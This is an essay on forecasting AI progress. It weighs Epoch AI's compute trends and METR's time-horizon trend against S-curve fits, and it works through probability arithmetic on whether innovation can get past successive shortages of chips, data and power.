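In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extends the trend in training compute, works out how much money, data, hardware and power that would require, and looks for an obvious reason why any of them would run short. It then predicts capabilities from benchmarks on which AI systems already improve with scale. It notes that extending the compute trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well.

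Comparing the trends in two inputs can show that they can't both continue, which extending each one alone would not reveal. Epoch AI reports that the compute in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, while the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips grows 2.3-fold. Both trends can continue for now because a single run uses only about 2.5% of that capacity. At those rates, however, one run would need all of it within about five to seven years, so at least one of the trends has to change by the early 2030s.

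Epoch AI also relies on substitutes, but specific ones. It thought developers could use up public text before 2027, and expected them to continue with images, video, and synthetic data for reasoning training. Epoch assumes less than Kurzweil does, because a forecaster can check whether a named substitute is working.

However, the method leaves out inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Epoch AI calls its forecast a minimum and says that breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict. In 2025 it cited proving a substantive new theorem as an example of a task where AI had not yet shown much improvement with scale. It thought AI might do this before 2030, and AI systems were doing it by 2026.

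*GATE* (2025), an economic model also from Epoch AI, adds a response to incentives by having society choose how much to invest in chips and in hardware and software research based on the expected benefits. This can explain why research effort grows when AI becomes more valuable. But the model leaves out limits on data and treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity, so it can't represent a shortage of text leading researchers to work on synthetic data.

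### How the S-curve forecast turned out

Ge and colleagues offered the main statistical case against extending METR's trend. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 models that had each been the best of their time, the latest from November 2025. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

They concede that this comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes is a large error by the first standard and a small one by the second. METR says it doesn't fit S-curves to its data because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

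The ceiling in this case was low. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, which Ge and colleagues dated to June 6, 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly have been above four and a half hours. METR had already published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15. About two weeks after Ge and colleagues' paper appeared, METR put the next version of Claude Opus at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

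Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which has received less attention. It treats the time horizon h as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The forecast put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, so the November result tested the predicted plateau, but the results from early 2026 did not. A working week is about 40 hours, and Cotra had calculated that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

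Neither model allows for a third technology, and Ge and colleagues leave experts to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. The conference version of the paper, *Position*, still places the single curve's inflection point in the past and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The failed forecast is evidence against the dates Ge and colleagues estimated, but it is much weaker evidence that new technologies will keep arriving, because reasoning training may have had more room to improve than they thought.

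### How long the flat stretches last

People who extend trends often reply that overall progress is a stack of S-curves, with a new one rising as each old one flattens. But we can't tell from this how long progress stays flat between curves. Ge and colleagues assume that new technologies arrive at equal intervals, but only to simplify their proof.

Funding for AI and interest in it collapsed in two "AI winters", one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. But chess programs kept improving through both, so a forecaster who tracked only chess would not have detected either winter.

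The length of a gap can matter more than whether one occurs. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 131 days for two years and then stalls while researchers look for a new method. If the search takes six months, the average doubling time over the whole period is 164 days, still shorter than the 196 days of METR's full record. If it takes two years, the average is 262 days. Alexander's few months of confusion would barely show on a graph, but a two-year search would put progress well below both trends.

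Sometimes the gap never ends, as with the airspeed record. An American SR-71 spy plane set it in 1976. Engineers already knew how to fly faster, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had gone twice as fast in 1967. But the government wanted photographs of other countries, and satellites could take them without risking a pilot. Few other customers needed such speed, so nobody paid for the next generation of aircraft. Alexander thinks a smart economist could have predicted this, even without knowing what the next engine would be.

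The equivalent for AI would be a loss of interest in better models, perhaps because existing ones already did most of what customers would pay for. A chip shortage would then end without anyone inventing a substitute. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons its trends might break.

### Which measure stays on trend

To say that a replacement kept progress "on trend", we need a scale for measuring progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no good one. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 1-hour to 2-hour tasks is as large an improvement as going from 10-hour to 20-hour tasks. Lewis argues that without such a scale, we can't establish either that AI is improving exponentially or that it is hitting a wall.

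Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so the measured horizon may overstate progress in those years. Outside the range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the same effect doesn't account for the horizon's rapid growth since then.

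The type of task matters too. Newsroom America reports that developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning for work whose success they can't easily define or quickly check, such as picking a research direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give to AI inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

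These figures measure different kinds of work, so they don't refute METR's. Real assignments are messier and have less clear standards of success. But the figures show that a new driver can keep one measure on trend while another falls behind. Faisal also reports some improvement on tasks that need judgment. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

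A forecaster who cares about automated programming can reasonably extend METR's curve for checkable tasks. Someone who wants to know when AI can manage a research program needs a trend for that kind of work, and the record for it is much shorter.

### Three shortages in a row

Even if each shortage is likely to produce a timely replacement, a long run of successes may not be. Suppose AI developers will face three binding constraints, one after another, and have an 80% chance of replacing each in time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of an unbroken trend is

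0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. With five constraints it would be 33%. For an 80% chance of getting past all three, developers would need about a 93% chance with each.

The outcomes probably aren't independent, because having many good ideas left to find in AI research would help with every shortage. Suppose there is an even chance that ideas are plentiful, which makes each replacement 95% likely, and an even chance that they are scarce, which makes each 65% likely. Each replacement is still 80% likely on average, but the chance of three successes rises to 57%. If the three always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%.

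In the 57% case, two timely replacements are evidence that ideas are plentiful, and they raise the chance of a third timely replacement from 80% to 85%. This is a reasonable argument for giving some weight to a trend that has already survived several limits, though the increase is small because two successes are only modest evidence.

Success can also make the next shortage worse. Reinforcement learning reduced the need for human text but increased the need for chips. If each of the three constraints has an 80% chance of being overcome, the chance of an unbroken trend is 51% when the outcomes are independent, and lower when each success makes the next one less likely. It can't fall below 40%, because the chance of at least one failure is highest when failures never coincide, and even then it is only 60%.

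Developers can improve their odds by working on several replacements at once. If two independent projects each have an 80% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. If developers did this for all three constraints, the trend would have an 88% chance of continuing.

But rival projects often depend on the same things. Suppose there is a 15% chance that something, such as a lack of chips for large experiments, defeats every project working on a given constraint. If one project alone has an 80% chance of success, a second raises the chance that at least one succeeds only to about 85%, and further projects can't raise it above 85%.

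| Assumption | Chance of replacing one constraint in time | Chance of getting past all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes, one project each | 80% | 51% |
| Ideas either plentiful or scarce | 80% | 57% |
| All succeed or fail together | 80% | 80% |
| Two independent projects for each | 96% | 88% |
| Two projects for each, with a shared 15% risk | 85% | 61% |

The 80% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure, but the table can still show whether a forecast is consistent. Someone who is 90% sure that the trend will continue through three separate limits has to assume very high odds of getting past each one, strong correlation between them, or many independent projects.

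In these figures, a three-month delay also counts as a break, just as a ten-year delay does. So a forecaster who gives an unbroken trend a 51% chance may still expect progress to be close to trend most of the time.

### What induced innovation adds to a forecast

Induced innovation gives forecasters a reason not to assume that progress will stop at a known limit. A forecast that holds methods fixed leaves out the way people change their methods in response to a shortage. An 1861 forecast of British cotton manufacturing would have left this out if it had assumed that the machines would never change.

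The strength of the response depends on conditions that a forecaster can check for each shortage.

1. The people who choose research projects feel the shortage. Look for a price they pay or a quota in the scarce input itself. Training researchers have quotas of chip time, but these give them little reason to save power.
2. The science needed for a replacement already exists. A prototype that works at small scale is good evidence. A list of proposals that nobody has tested is much weaker.
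3. Researchers can develop the replacement without using much of the scarce input. A shortage of text doesn't prevent experiments with synthetic data, whereas a shortage of chips limits experiments of almost every kind.
4. The delay is short compared with the time left before the constraint binds. This includes the time to build and adopt the replacement as well as to invent it.

A forecaster should make a much smaller allowance for a slowdown when a shortage meets all four conditions than when it meets none. The forecaster should check separately for known methods and new supply, which can keep a trend going without any invention. In the compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, for example, a forecaster could keep the projected chip shortage and add faster algorithmic progress only where there is evidence that the four conditions hold.

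None of the conditions determines how fast progress will be afterward. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, but the shortage of text did not imply that figure. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. By November, Faisal reports, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

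The choice of slope can matter more to a forecast than the chance of a break in the trend. Suppose the time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take a 50-fold increase, which is 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would get there in mid-2028, or in mid-2029 if progress stalled for a year. At the 196-day doubling time of METR's full record, it would get there in late 2029 even without a stall.
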